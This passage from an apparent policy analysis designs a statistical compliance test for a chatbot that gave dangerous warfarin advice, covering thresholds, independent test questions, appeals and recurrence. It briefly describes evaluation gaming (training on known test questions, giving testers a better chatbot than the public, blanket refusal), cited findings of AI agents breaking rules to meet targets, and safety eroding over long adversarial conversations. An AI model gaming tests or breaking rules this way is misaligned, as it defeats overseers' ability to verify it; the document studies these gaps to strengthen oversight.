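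### The test that stops the clock

The daily penalty ends when the company passes a test, and the test needs a numerical threshold. Requiring zero failures forever would repeat the dispute over perfect compliance in the Grok case. For example, the authority could allow the dangerous answer in at most 0.1% of relevant conversations.

If a chatbot fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, for a rate of 0.1%, a tester needs just over 2,995 clean tests, which in practice means 3,000.

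This rule can penalize developers that have repaired the flaw. A chatbot that fails only once in 5,000 conversations has a fifth of the permitted failure rate, yet it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. If it does, the company keeps paying for a flaw it has repaired, which weakens the incentive to repair as much as wrongly clearing a flawed system does. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer.

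| Failures allowed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 5 | 10,520 | 98% |

In every row, a chatbot that fails at exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing. The authority must choose the row before the test. Otherwise, a company with one failure in 3,000 conversations could ask for another 1,750 and count them all together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rule chosen after someone has seen the results needs a new calculation.

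If a company can take the test as often as it likes, a chatbot that fails in exactly 0.1% of conversations is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 tries. The authority can keep the total chance of a wrong pass from exceeding 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and halving it for each later test. With two failures allowed, the first test then needs about 7,230 conversations and the second about 8,130.

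*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure that has not yet appeared, which would be useful if a repair might have created a new flaw. This method is more flexible because the bound stays valid no matter when the tester stops. But a company and a court will probably find a fixed number easier to understand.

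#### Tests that are really independent

The arithmetic holds only if each conversation is a separate piece of evidence. A laboratory that writes 120 questions and rewords each one 25 times has 3,000 conversations but much less information, because a chatbot that gets one version right will often get the others right too. Kaur estimates that with a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 between versions, conversations in groups of 25 provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent ones. The 3,000 conversations would then count as roughly 880, and a clean result would support a bound of 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

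*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would break rules to meet a target. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, never did so in 80 runs. Because those runs came from 40 scenarios with two versions each, the researchers counted scenarios rather than runs, and could conclude only that the model's failure rate was probably below 8.8%.

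With thousands of conversations to check, another AI model will usually judge which answers are dangerous. If it misses a fifth of the dangerous answers, 3,000 clean results support an upper bound of 0.125% on the rate of dangerous answers. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, even a chatbot that gives no dangerous answers will often fail the test. A pharmacist should therefore check every answer the model flags and a sample of those it does not.

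The laboratory should run the same test on the unrepaired chatbot. If the old version passes too, the test does not show that the repair worked. Kaur recommends a similar check against a model known to have the problem, and says laboratories almost never report the result.

#### Why the developer must not see the questions

A developer that knows the test questions can train the chatbot to answer those and little else. The test would then measure only what the chatbot had memorized, and the 3/n rule would not apply to the answers other people get. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep secret sets of test questions. Each set works only once, because the developer can record every question that reaches its system, so the laboratory has to write new questions for each test. It should also send some through ordinary accounts so that the developer cannot give the testers a better chatbot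 than the public gets.

Secrecy makes the flaw harder to fix, because engineers need to see what went wrong. After a failed test, the laboratory can hand over all the failures and write a new set of conversations for the next attempt. At an invented price of €3 a conversation, a test of 7,230 conversations costs about €21,700, which is less than a third of one day's penalty for the large company but four days' revenue for the small one. The authority could pay for every company's first test and charge only for repeats.

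The authority should assign the testing laboratory and bill the developer, because a strict laboratory will lose customers if developers choose and pay their own testers. However, there may not be many qualified laboratories to assign.

A developer could still pass by making the chatbot refuse every question about medicines. The test therefore needs a second part, with harmless questions on the same subject that the chatbot must still answer, say, 95% as often as before. The XSTest suite uses 250 safe questions to check for this kind of excessive refusal. The drawback is that the authority gains some say over how useful a product has to be. A company should remain free to withdraw the feature instead, but it should not be able to present the withdrawal as a repair.

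#### What the test cannot promise

A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If 20,000 people a day ask about blood thinners and painkillers, that rate would mean 20 dangerous answers a day. A limit of 0.01% would allow two, but the simplest test for it would need 30,000 conversations.

Testers can get more from fewer questions by asking each one many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer and used the questions most likely to do so to predict results for a much larger set. In forecasts for 90,000 questions based on only 900, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts can help testers decide where to look, but they are too rough to determine whether a company owes €70,000.

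The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur found that two popular sets of harmful test questions bore little resemblance to a sample of what people ordinarily ask chatbots. For the warfarin flaw, the laboratory should base its test questions on real users' questions, with names and other personal details removed.

Hostile users weaken the guarantee further, because they choose the questions most likely to produce harmful answers and keep trying. Even if ordinary questions produce harmful answers only 0.1% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Persisting within a single conversation can also work. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had almost always responded safely at first did so only about 45% of the time by the eleventh step.

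AI agents carry out tasks in several stages, so it matters whether a failed attempt wipes out earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with four stages and ten clean tests of each. Those tests can support a 1% limit on the risk of success over as many as 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

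The authority can therefore set a numerical limit for an accidental harm like the warfarin advice, but testing a flaw that attackers exploit also requires skilled people trying to trigger it. Kaur points out that each expert's whole session counts as one test, however many questions it contains. Twenty sessions without a failure would show only that such an expert succeeds in less than about 14% of sessions. For these flaws, the authority would have to settle for a standard based on testing effort, such as twenty sessions of a fixed length without a failure.

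### When the company disputes the result

A company facing a penalty of €70,000 a day has good reason to contest every finding. Pausing the penalty while a finding is contested, as OSHA does, would encourage companies to contest more, but letting it accrue through years of litigation could force a company to drop a good defence.

A fast review reduces both problems. A panel with a statistician and a relevant expert, here a pharmacist, could decide within 14 days whether the laboratory counted correctly. The penalty would keep growing, but the company would pay the disputed money into an account and get it back with interest if it won. It could still appeal to a court on questions of law.

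Fast panels make more mistakes than slow courts, and an authority has to pay experts to be available at short notice. The panel also cannot help if the authority lacked the power to impose the penalty, which is why Norway lost its case against Meta.

### When a later version brings the flaw back

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may lack some of the fixes made to the old one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones broke safety rules less often on average. The improvement was steady for Claude and GPT models but less steady for Gemini and Qwen.

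Other comparisons are more mixed. Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors in nine model families, and the newer agents broke rules more often in four families and less often in five. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against newer GPT and Claude models than against older ones, but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Booth's *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and the older GPT-4o to 52, though a gap that size could be due to chance.

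Changes can also be large improvements. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people of some extremely harmful ideas about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones, and credits this partly to the research itself. These studies show that an authority should not assume a repair will last, but they do not show how often repairs are lost, because none of them followed one repaired flaw through several releases.

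The order could therefore require the company to repeat the test, with new questions, before each major release for two years. If the flaw returned, it would count as the same flaw. The company would have three days to go back to the older version, after which the penalty would resume at its last rate with no new cure period. With a written rule on recurrence, the authority would not have to prove that the flaw had never gone away, as OSHA has to do with hazards.

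Every flaw a developer repaired would add a test to its next release, so the burden would grow with each repair. The authority should end the duty to test for a flaw after two years without a recurrence, at the risk that the flaw returns unnoticed in the third.

### The warfarin case from report to closure

| Day | What happens | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pharmacist files a report. The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12 of her 40 conversations | €0 |
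| 10 | A laboratory gets dangerous advice in 27 of 200 new conversations. The authority sends the notice, and the 30-day cure period begins | €0 |
| 13 | The company adds a warning to answers about blood thinners | €0 |
| 38 | The company says it has repaired the flaw and asks for a test | €0 |
| 43 | The laboratory finds 66 dangerous answers in 7,230 conversations, mostly about brand-name painkillers. The penalty counts from day 41 | €210,000 |
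| 45 | The company asks for a review | €350,000 |
| 59 | The panel rejects 8 of the 66 findings and upholds 58, far above the two allowed | €1.33 million |
| 60 | The company switches the feature off at the end of the day, which stops the clock | €1.4 million |
| 90 | A repaired version gives one dangerous answer in 8,130 conversations and still answers 96% as many harmless questions as before. The feature returns | €1.4 million |
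| 97 | The laboratory holds 500 conversations through ordinary accounts and finds no dangerous answers | €1.4 million |
| 270 | The company's test of its next model finds 19 dangerous answers in 7,230. It delays the release and repairs the model first | €1.4 million |
| 820 | Two years after the repair, the authority closes the case | €1.4 million |

The first repair cut the failure rate from about 13% to under 1%, but the company had mainly fixed the chatbot's answers to the questions in the pharmacist's report. If the laboratory had reused those questions, it would probably have passed the chatbot on day 43.

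The company paid €1.4 million in penalties over the 20 days and earned €1 million by leaving the feature on. It would have done better to switch the feature off on day 41, unless it saw more than about a 29% chance that the panel would overturn the result. The company also kept about €1 million that it gained during the cure period by running the flawed version instead of a repaired one. To recover that gain too, an authority would need to add a fine for the earlier delay, and would then lose some of the goodwill that a cure period creates.

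The check on day 97 covered 500 answers, too few to prove that the failure rate was below 0.1%. It could still detect whether the company had given the laboratory the repaired chatbot and the public the original one, because about 65 of the 500 answers would then have been dangerous.
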